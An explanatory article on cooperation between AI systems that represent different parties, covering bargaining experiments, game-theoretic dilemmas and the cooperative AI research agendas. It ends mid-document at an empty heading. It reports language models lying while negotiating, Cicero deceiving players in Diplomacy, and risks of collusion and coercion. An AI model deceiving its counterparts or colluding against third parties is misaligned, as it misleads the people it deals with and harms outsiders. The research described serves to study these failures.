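# Cooperation between AI systems that represent different people and organisations

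## AI systems that act for different people: the basic terms

Researchers in computer science, economics and game theory study cooperation between AI systems that represent different people and organisations. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An AI representative is an AI system that makes offers, decisions or commitments for one party, called its principal, in dealings with others. A principal may be a person, a firm or a state. Researchers want to know when representatives of different principals reach results that benefit all of those principals, and why they often fail to.

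AI systems have begun to negotiate commercial deals for companies and individuals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor purchases with thousands of suppliers, and that a tool called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. When the other side also uses an AI representative, the two systems bargain with each other.

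### One sale, two representatives

In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), one AI representative has to buy a kilogram of rice and another has to sell it. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2.00, so it should pay no more than that. The seller can get $1.00 on the open market, so it should accept no less. Each of these limits is a reservation price, the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. Any price between $1.00 and $2.00 leaves both principals better off than no deal. Economists call such a sale *bilateral trade*. The range between the limits is usually called the zone of possible agreement (*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, 2026). When the limits are private, neither side knows how wide this zone is or whether it exists, so each has to infer this from the other's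 offers and messages.

The sale creates a gain of $1.00 for the buyer and seller to share. At a price of $1.50, each gets 50 cents. At $1.10, the buyer gets 90 cents and the seller gets 10. Both want a sale but disagree about the price. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive situation, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. It lies between pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the other, and pure conflict of interest, as in chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which set out an agenda for this field, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue that pure conflict of interest is rare. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, if games are classified by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

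Private limits give each side a reason to mislead. A seller who claims that the rice cost $1.40 may get a better price than one who admits to $1.00, but if both sides exaggerate enough, a sale that would have helped both falls through. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens if the parties are free to walk away and will be honest only when it benefits them.

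Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, behave in such a bargain. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba haggled over ten cheap goods, each against a copy of itself, with up to six rounds of offers and messages. They closed between 97.5% and 100% of the deals in every condition. This was an easier test than the case covered by the 1983 theorem, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's and a deal was always worth making. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also rated the honesty of the messages from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Representatives with private information averaged between about 1.0 and 1.8, below the score for withholding. Surprisingly, this did not get them better deals. Where only one side knew both limits,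 that side ended up with the smaller share.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was the profit of the principal the model represented. When the trained model played both buyer and seller, it closed fewer deals than before training, and the two principals' combined gain fell by up to 14% of the available surplus where only one side knew both limits. The finding comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the size of the effect may well differ in stronger systems.

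### Equilibrium and the Pareto frontier

Judging whether an outcome was worse than it needed to be requires a standard that favours no party. The usual standard comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In the rice example, going from no sale to a sale at $1.50 is a Pareto improvement, but raising the price from $1.10 to $1.50 is not, because the buyer loses what the seller gains. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that allow no further Pareto improvement, and it includes a sale at any price from $1.00 to $2.00. The standard does not measure fairness, so a sale at $1.01 meets it just as fully as a sale at $1.50.

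The concept of equilibrium is used to predict which outcomes self-interested parties will settle into. An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) is a combination of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. For example, a buyer and a seller might each name a price at the same moment in a single round, with a sale at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both name $1.50, neither gains by changing its price, because a lower bid or a higher asking price loses the sale. The same holds at other prices, such as $1.20, so there are many equilibria, and the two sides prefer different ones.

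There is also a bad equilibrium. Suppose the buyer offers $1.00 and the seller asks $2.00, so no sale takes place. The buyer could make the sale happen alone only by paying the full $2.00, and the seller only by accepting $1.00. Neither would gain anything by doing so, so neither changes their price, and they miss out on a dollar of possible gain between them. An equilibrium can therefore be far from the Pareto frontier.

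### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Unlike the rice example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most studied game in this literature, has no good equilibria. In one version, two representatives, A and B, have agreed to swap goods by post. Each can cooperate by sending its goods or defect by keeping them, and must choose before it learns what the other did. They deal with each other only once. The payoffs below come from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). A's payoff is listed first in each cell, and higher is better.

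| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A one point more whatever B does, and game theorists call such a choice strictly dominant. The table is symmetric, so the same reasoning holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

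Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium. A party that switches alone from it drops from 1 to 0, while in each of the other three outcomes at least one party gains by switching to defection. Of the four outcomes, it is the only one off the Pareto frontier. Cleverer representatives would still end up there, since the argument already assumes that both reason without error. Exchanging messages beforehand would not help by itself, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs.

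The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, gives the example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. One user with such an assistant is better off, but if everyone has one, nobody can get a table. The survey also cites a 2024 test called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best models at the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

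A commitment binds one's future action in a way that others can rely on, and the right form of commitment would change the result. If A binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, B gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so B defects and A gets 0. If A instead binds itself to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect otherwise, and B can verify this before choosing, then B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. It is difficult to make such a commitment credible. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would let it in, but only if it will move on and not stay in that driver's lane, and the first car has no way to guarantee that it will.

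### Conflict without fighting

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that does not lie on the Pareto frontier. This is broader than the everyday sense of a fight or quarrel, and they note that other writers often use the word more narrowly. The definition does not require hostility, so it includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a rice sale that fails although both sides stood to gain.

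Negotiations that end in agreement can also involve conflict in this sense. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer that knew more than the seller about consumer demand bargained over a quantity and a payment. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of them, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, when ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. The delay lost them between 21% and 34% of the greatest gain they could have shared. Both sides would have been better off signing the same contracts earlier. The percentages depend on an assumed cost for each extra round, which Liang and Xu treat as a stress test, not an estimate of what delay costs a real firm.

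The broad definition also leaves out some things that many people would call conflict. If A defects while B cooperates, A gets 4 and B gets 0. No other outcome would help B without hurting A, so this cell lies on the frontier and doesn't count as conflict. It is exploitation, and a representative that avoids conflict may still serve its principal badly. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which parties with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two drivers trying to avoid a crash swerve to the same side.

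### Vertical and horizontal problems

Much work on AI safety is about whether an AI system does what the people it works for want. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, because one party, the principal, has priority over the other. In a "horizontal" problem, the preferences of several principals all count, and the aim is for systems that serve different principals to reach good joint outcomes.

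The problems can occur separately, as an example with two self-driving cars shows. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), each car can take the motorway, worth 6, or a road along the beach, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. A car that takes the motorway when its passenger would have preferred the sea view has failed vertically. Suppose instead that both passengers share their cars' preferences exactly. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both go there and get 3 each, and the passengers end up in a traffic jam even though their cars serve them faithfully. If the cars could bind themselves to toss a coin and send one car each way, each could expect 4, the average of 6 and 2.

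A jam is a mild loss, but Sourbut and colleagues prove that there is no general limit to how bad the result can be. Even if every representative shares its principal's preferences perfectly and makes no mistakes, a game's only equilibrium can be one in which nearly everything that could be lost is lost. A Prisoner's Dilemma with more extreme payoffs makes this plausible. If the payoff for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 3.9 and the payoff for mutual defection falls from 1 to 0.1, defection still dominates, and each side gets 3.8 points less than it would from mutual cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 4.

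The proof shows that such games exist, but not how common they are. Solving the vertical problem for each system separately therefore does not always solve the horizontal one. Nor does solving the horizontal problem always solve the vertical one, since two representatives may cooperate well while pursuing goals that neither principal holds. Sourbut and colleagues find that the principals reach the Pareto frontier when their representatives share their preferences and have perfect skill, both alone and together. Even then, the total benefit may not be the largest possible, because the representatives may weigh the principals' interests against each other differently from how the principals' own payoffs would.

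### How AI representatives differ from human ones

People have long sent lawyers, brokers and diplomats to bargain for them, and most of the terms above apply equally well to these human agents. Software agents differ from human ones in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder.

AI representatives are easy to copy, and many people may use the same product. As Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, a representative may therefore deal with a near-copy of itself, and the two will then tend to make the same choices. Principals can also show each other their representatives' code, which makes a conditional promise more credible than one backed only by a person's word. Full disclosure is often unrealistic, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that, in theory, two representatives can reach the same cooperative outcomes as with full access to each other's code if each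 sees only a single number for how similar they are.

Someone who has a representative's code can also run it in advance to see what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. Where distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation allows equilibria that are better for both players. In some other games, adding the option to simulate leaves both strictly worse off.

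AI representatives can also act much faster than people can follow. Conitzer and Oesterheld recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-speed trading programs played a major part. Those programs were trading and did not negotiate with one another, but losses that grow that fast would be a concern wherever a person has to notice a mistake before anyone can stop it.

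## The 2020 agenda: four capacities that cooperation needs

In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed making cooperation a separate field of AI research. They called the field cooperative AI and defined it as research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They thought AI researchers had put too much effort into games where cooperation is impossible. They described four capacities that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They took the parties' preferences as given, so they left aside the vertical problem of aligning each system's goals with its principal's.

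### The focus on zero-sum games

AI's most famous successes against opponents came in backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft. These are all zero-sum games, where the players' interests are completely opposed and they have nothing to cooperate about. Researchers liked them partly because they are unusually tractable. With two players, the strategy that guarantees the best result against the toughest opponent is also an equilibrium strategy, and an efficient algorithm can find it. If there are several equilibria, the players don't need to aim for the same one, because the strategies are interchangeable. The rice sale is harder in this respect, since a buyer who aims for $1.20 and a seller who aims for $1.50 end up with no sale.

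Dafoe and colleagues argue that zero-sum games are unrepresentative of real life, partly because most games in a count of 144 two-player games contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two can usually gain by joining forces against the third. But these are facts about possible games, and the count weights every game equally, regardless of how often people face it. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is also rare in the real world, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

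To measure what researchers were citing, they used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about several interacting agents into three groups: common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of citations of multi-agent work went to the conflicting-interest group, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. The keywords are only a rough proxy, and 10–15% is still a minority. The figures show that AI researchers cited proportionally more work on conflict than researchers in neighbouring fields did, but not that they ignored cooperation.

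By 2020, some AI researchers had moved on to Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score, and Overcooked, in which they run a kitchen together. Since everyone in these games has the same goal, nobody has a reason to lie or break a promise. Dafoe and colleagues wanted more work on mixed-motive situations, where the players' goals partly conflict and they can have a reason to do either.

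### Understanding

As Dafoe and colleagues use the term, a party has understanding when its behaviour adequately accounts for the consequences of its actions and for what others will do. This doesn't require explicit reasoning, so a sports team that has learned to coordinate through long practice also has understanding.

The 2020 agenda gives the example of a game between two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, but would also like to work together. Row is happy with either problem as long as they both work on it. If both choose C, each gets 1. If Row chooses D while Column chooses C, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. If Column chooses D, Row gets 1 by also choosing D and loses 0.1 by choosing C. Row therefore does better on average by choosing D whenever it puts the chance that Column will choose C below about 52%.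 Knowing that Column prefers C would be enough for Row to avoid choosing D by mistake.

Learning what others want is a large open problem. People cannot fully state their preferences, and may not be aware of all of them. A system can try to infer preferences from behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, but this often works only if its designers build in enough prior knowledge. Moving to a new cooperative arrangement is harder than keeping an old one going, because the parties have to imagine the new one without having experienced it.

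More understanding does not always help parties cooperate. Suppose two parties know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Both will defect in the tenth round, because nothing comes after it. Cooperating in the ninth round then earns no reward in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, but it reaches the first only if each party knows that the other knows the number of rounds, and so on through at least as many levels as there are rounds. Parties with a shallower understanding of each other can cooperate for longer. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that reflection can lead people to think of defecting.

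### Communication

Players who know each other's preferences can still fail to coordinate when a game has several equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 1. A hunter who chooses hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone loses 1.2. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, and a hunter who thinks the other is less than about 55% likely to hunt stag should choose hare. Communication can solve this problem. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best choice is stag, which gives the first a reason to hunt stag too.

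Talk achieves less in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Dafoe and colleagues use these payoffs, with Row's listed first:

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row drives straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants the other to swerve. Row can announce that it will drive straight, but Column may pretend not to hear or not to believe it, so the two can still crash however much they talk.

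Communication faces practical obstacles even when the parties' interests agree. They need some common ground to understand a message at all. A self-driving car has to interpret a police officer's wave, and it may need to signal to the cars behind it that it has stopped in a narrow car park because another car is about to pull out. Delay is another obstacle. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow could take more than 12 hours to process, and the two governments later installed a hotline.

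For representatives of different principals, the central open problem is how to make honest communication possible when they could gain by lying. Dafoe and colleagues discuss several partial answers. A party can send a costly signal, which a dishonest party would lose too much by faking. A well-designed procedure can make the truth the most advantageous answer, although the theorem about private prices in bilateral trade shows that this has limits. Cryptography can let someone use a piece of information for one narrow purpose while its owner keeps the rest private. Dafoe and colleagues also ask which norms machines should follow, for example whether they should always disclose that they are machines and commit to avoiding deception.

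### Cicero, a test in the game of Diplomacy

In 2022, Meta's researchers reported in *Science* on Cicero, an AI system that needed both understanding and communication to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players command the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. Cicero combined a language model with a planning system that predicted the other players' moves, partly from what they had said. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

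Meta's researchers had tried to keep Cicero honest by tying its messages to the moves it was planning, and described it as largely honest and helpful to its partners. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024). In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England, then promised England support in the North Sea and told Germany that England had been fooled. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but more through tactics than conversation, and it was not good at either persuading or deceiving. Its victories are therefore weaker evidence of skilled communication than they first seemed. Because Cicero dates from 2022, they also provide little evidence of how well current language models would do.

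### Commitment

Cicero's partners had no way to make it keep its promises. This is a commitment problem, which can remain even when everyone knows all the relevant facts. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the drivers behind. The waiting driver would let them pass, but one of them might take the space, and none can credibly promise not to.

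Commitments can be unconditional or conditional. An invading general who burns the boats commits unconditionally, because the army can no longer retreat, whatever the enemy does. Unconditional commitment works in Chicken. If Row visibly fixes its steering wheel, Column gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by crashing, so it swerves. But if both fix their wheels at the same moment, they crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players instead need a conditional commitment, which is a promise to cooperate only if the other does.

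Commitments can also be unilateral, made by one party alone, or multilateral, taking effect only if several parties consent, as with a legal contract. Unilateral unconditional commitments are usually the easiest to make, since a party need only take a step that is hard to reverse. Unilateral conditional ones are much harder, because the party must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. In the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, each member US state commits to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Once enough have joined, these separate conditional promises amount to a joint unconditional one.

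Dafoe and colleagues list four kinds of device that can make a commitment credible, besides simply moving first or destroying one's other options:

- **Reputation** works as collateral, because a party that cheats today loses future business.
- **Delegation** hands the decision to a trusted third party or a central authority.
- **Contracts** attach a penalty to a breach, usually with a court behind them.
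- **Hardware**, together with cryptography and "smart contracts" (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), may bind the parties without a central authority. Tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could likewise provide evidence after an accident.

Much of this had not yet been built in 2020. The open problems included designing languages in which machines can state precise commitments, and algorithms that choose the best commitment and predict how others will respond to it.

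### Institutions

Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape how people deal with one another. They can change which equilibrium people expect, or change the game itself. The simplest change is to repeat the game. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 4. A player using tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Defecting once against this strategy gains 1 point. If there is another round, the tit-for-tat player defects in return, and a player who has gone back to cooperating gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting once therefore leaves a player worse off on average when the chance of another round is above one in three. The threshold is the same for a player who defects permanently.

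Congestion charges, one of Dafoe and colleagues' driving examples, change the payoffs directly. In the earlier example, two self-driving cars both took the motorway and got 3 each. Suppose each car on the motorway pays a toll worth 2, which goes to whoever takes the beach road. If one car goes each way, the motorway car gets 6 minus 2 and the beach car gets 2 plus 2, so each has 4. Neither gains by switching roads. The beach car would get 1 on the motorway, and the motorway car would get 0 on the beach road, where nobody would be left to pay the toll.

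Institutions can arise without anyone designing them. Drivers in many places kept to one side of the road before any law required it, a self-sustaining pattern that Dafoe and colleagues call a convention. A norm adds informal rewards and punishments to a convention. On early file-sharing networks, for instance, users could refuse to share with people who did not share in return. A network's designers can later turn such a norm into a formal rule by slowing the service for users who do not share.

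One open problem is how mixed groups of people and machines will develop and enforce norms. Another is whether AI can design institutions, with people specifying what a voting system or market should achieve and a learning algorithm working out the rules. The resulting rules might work better than any that people have designed, but be too complicated for people to understand. That would be a serious drawback in a voting system, since people may trust elections partly because the rules are simple.

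### Why start early

Dafoe and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, research on cooperation should be done early. Cooperation relies on vocabularies, precedents, protocols and institutions that people inherit. Once many AI systems depend on a particular protocol for dealing with each other, a better one may be hard to introduce, because no system gains by switching alone. A poor convention can therefore become fixed without anyone having chosen it. Dafoe and colleagues want the systems that people deploy now to be compatible with later advances in cooperation.

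This argument is plausible, though they do not estimate how likely such lock-in is. Early standards can also turn out to be the bad ones, since their designers know the least about the systems that will use them. The argument seems to support doing the research early and keeping protocols easy to replace more strongly than it supports settling on particular protocols soon.

### Skills that also serve coercion

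Better cooperation among some parties can harm others, as when sellers collude on prices. Dafoe and colleagues also concede that the same skills can serve coercion, meaning the use of threats or force to get something from someone. This problem is harder to separate from their own programme. A representative that understands what the other side wants can also find its weak points. If it learns to send messages that others accept as honest, it can use that skill to deceive them. A device that makes promises credible will usually make threats credible too. In Chicken, the driver who fixes the steering wheel in place averts a crash by forcing the other to give way.

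Some coercion also supports cooperation. A contract works partly because each side accepts that it will face punishment for a breach, so removing every coercive ability from an AI representative would be a mistake.

Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good for welfare overall. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part. Gains in coercive skill, they argue, tend to cancel out when both sides make them, just as two chess players who both train hard end up about where they started relative to each other. They also note that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic ones.

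The chess comparison is the weakest part of this argument. It requires both sides to improve at about the same rate, but a firm or state with a much better representative than its rivals would have an advantage that nothing offsets. The comparison also works less well for threats that destroy something when carried out than for threats that only transfer wealth. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this second limit, and reply that deterrence often restrains destructive abilities too.

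The 2020 agenda suggests looking for skills that favour cooperation more than coercion. Contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than devices that let one party bind itself alone, and a channel for messages that are easy to send does limited harm if the recipient can ignore them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, has adopted a version of this idea under the name "differential progress". It wants to support work that advances cooperative abilities faster than abilities that are also useful for deceiving or disempowering others. It remains unclear whether researchers can separate the two kinds of ability in practice. The foundation has funded a 2025–2026 project by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop ways of measuring coercive capabilities in AI systems.

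### From an agenda to a field

In May 2021, Dafoe and five others, including Kate Larson of the University of Waterloo, made the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* article, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. The article, which Larson's university summarised in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, so someone has to work on it deliberately.

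The 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues also led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which the *Nature* article announced. The foundation began with a $15 million philanthropic commitment. According to the foundation, one of its early grants was $500,000 for a laboratory under Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University to work on the field's theoretical foundations.

In 2025 the foundation published the survey by Hammond and colleagues as its first technical report. The survey focuses on how groups of AI systems can fail rather than on the skills that cooperation needs. It sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and describes seven risk factors that can lead to them. Two of these are close to the 2020 agenda: information asymmetries, in which one party knows something that another does not, and problems of commitment and trust.

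The other five have more to do with how whole populations of systems behave:

- **Network effects:** a small change in some agents, or in how they are connected, can greatly change what the whole group does.
- **Selection pressures:** training, and people's choices about which agents to use, can favour undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** systems that keep adapting to one another can produce feedback loops that are hard to predict.
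- **Emergent agency:** a combination of harmless systems can have goals or abilities that none of them has separately.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents create new weaknesses and new forms of attack.

A developer could give one AI representative all the skills on the 2020 list and still not know how a million copies of it would behave together. Hammond and colleagues note that developers test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon interact, and they call for tests with several agents at once. They also want secure protocols for interactions between agents, and work on who is liable when no single system caused the harm.

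The foundation's latest priorities continue in the same direction. In June 2026 it announced a fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*) for research on large numbers of agents deployed by different parties. The fund covers the science of agent networks, ways to monitor agents after deployment, and realistic test environments such as virtual marketplaces. It also covers stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, so part of the 2020 list remains, now as a question about infrastructure.

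According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, its research director, Lewis Hammond, named three promising areas at the summer school in August 2026: evaluations with several agents, detecting and preventing collusion, and "agentic inequality", which concerns unequal access to capable agents.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also become more selective about which cooperation problems it funds. In its guidance for doctoral students, *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, it says it believes the most important failures happen between agents with different objectives. Proposals about agents that share one goal are therefore much less likely to score well on impact, and the foundation will generally not consider work on aligning one AI system with one principal. It plans to revise its research priorities in 2027.

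## The 2023 agenda: why well-aligned agents can still do badly together

The 2020 agenda left the vertical problem of alignment to other researchers. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that solving it would still leave substantial work to do on cooperation. They begin with a game in which two agents want almost the same thing as the public and still produce the worst possible result. They then discuss ways to avoid such results, first methods that people also use and then ones that suit only software.

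### The Traveler's Dilemma

Two AI agents provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. The public cares only about the quality of the service. Each agent cares about that too, but it also gets a bonus of 4 if it chooses the lower quality, or 2 if both choose the same. Game theorists call this the Traveler's Dilemma, after a 1994 paper by the economist Kaushik Basu.

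If both choose 7, each gets 7 plus 2, which is 9. If one of them drops to 6, the service gets worse, but that agent collects the whole bonus and ends up with 10. The other gets 6, and would have done better by going down to 5. The same temptation exists at every level:

| Choices | Quality of the service | Payoff of the lower chooser | Payoff of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
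| 6 and 7 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The choices stop falling when both agents choose 0. Neither can go lower, and an agent that raised its choice alone would lose its 2 points. This is the game's only equilibrium, and each agent gets 2 points when it could have had 9.

### The objection that alignment is enough

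If both agents cared only about the quality of the service, neither would have any reason to go below 7. Perfect alignment with one shared goal would therefore solve this problem, but the game shows that a small departure from that goal can cause a large loss.

AI representatives face a more serious difficulty. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the same game could arise between two agents that each serve a different group of people perfectly, if the groups' interests conflict slightly. Neither agent would then have a flaw for its developer to fix, as with the two self-driving cars that both took the motorway.

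In a talk in December 2023, Conitzer described how two Amazon sellers' pricing software drove the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a book on genetics, up to $24 million. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, while the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so the prices rose by roughly a quarter each round. The case shows how badly programs can interact, but it is weak evidence about well-aligned agents because these programs followed crude rules and pursued no goal.

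### The size of the bonus and strict rationality

A bonus of 4 is large on a scale from 0 to 7, so these agents are not very close to perfect alignment. An agent that goes one step below a matching choice loses 1 in quality and gains half the bonus, so it benefits from undercutting only if the bonus is above 2. With a bonus of 1, each agent gets 7.5 when both choose 7, and an agent that switched to 6 would get 7. Both choosing 7 is therefore an equilibrium, as is every lower matching pair. The agents could still get stuck at a low quality, but they would have no incentive to move down to it.

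However, the threshold depends on the size of the steps. If the agents can choose quality in hundredths, an agent that goes 0.01 lower loses 0.01, and any bonus above 0.02 makes that worthwhile. Quality still falls from 7 to 0, but in 700 steps. By adding quality levels, Conitzer and Oesterheld can bring the agents arbitrarily close to perfect alignment and still get this result.

The slide also depends on how far the agents reason. No belief about the other agent makes 7 the best choice, so a rational agent rules it out. To rule out 6, it must also expect the other agent to be rational. To rule out 5, it must also expect the other agent to expect this of it, and each lower number adds another level. An agent that stops after two levels may well choose 5, which is still a decent service. The version with the smallest bonus requires the most reasoning, because it has 700 steps and agents would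 need hundreds of levels to reach 0 by reasoning.

Agents that learn by trial and error might get to 0 without this reasoning, since each step down immediately raises the payoff of the agent that takes it. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms that consider only their own payoff would converge to 0 and 0. This is plausible, but they give no experiment for this game, and simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest that some of these algorithms are less predictable.

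### Repeating the game

Conitzer and Oesterheld use the simpler Prisoner's Dilemma for most of their agenda, with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The best-known way to get the players to cooperate is to repeat the game, as with tit for tat.

A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round. Suppose both players use it, and a payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be no next round.

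A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3γ + 3γ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects now gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, so γ must be at least 1/3. With γ at 1/2, for example, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5. With γ at 1/5, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25.

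This is the same threshold as for tit for tat, but grim trigger's threat is more credible because once both players expect permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, may prefer to skip a punishment that would start a cycle of retaliation. Grim trigger's weakness is that a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that repetition is enough. They note that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. When a game does repeat, the threshold for γ rises as the gains from cooperation shrink. If mutual cooperation gave each player 2 instead of 3, γ would have to be at least 2/3. They also describe a 2015 model in which players on a social network hear from their neighbours about defections and may punish the defector too. As the model's parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation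 fell suddenly from all the players to none. A small change in circumstances could therefore end cooperation across a whole network.

### Disarming step by step

Players who will meet only once can sometimes change the game before they play it. In a disarmament game, they take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. The idea is modelled on nuclear disarmament, where neither side wants to scrap most of its warheads before the other has scrapped any.

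Giving up defection all at once does not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other player would exploit it. Smaller steps look more promising. Suppose A binds itself to defect with a probability of at most 90%. If B makes no commitment in return, A's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.9. If B makes the same commitment, they each get 1.2. If both lower the limit to 80%, they each get 1.4. Each step lowers the expected payoff of the player who takes it by 0.1 and raises the other's by 0.3, so each player has a reason to continue as long as it expects the other to follow.

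The difficulty is that whoever takes the last step gives something up and gets nothing in return, so players who can foresee a last step may never start. They therefore need a schedule that gives neither player a reason to stop. If they can remove only whole actions, they cannot always reach a good outcome, and determining whether they can is computationally hard in general. Deng and Conitzer proved that cooperation is always attainable if players can also remove particular probabilities of acting, as in the example. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this approach suits AI, because developers could take turns adding lines of code that rule out certain behaviour. Each side would still have to verify what the other's code can do.

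### Dealing with a copy

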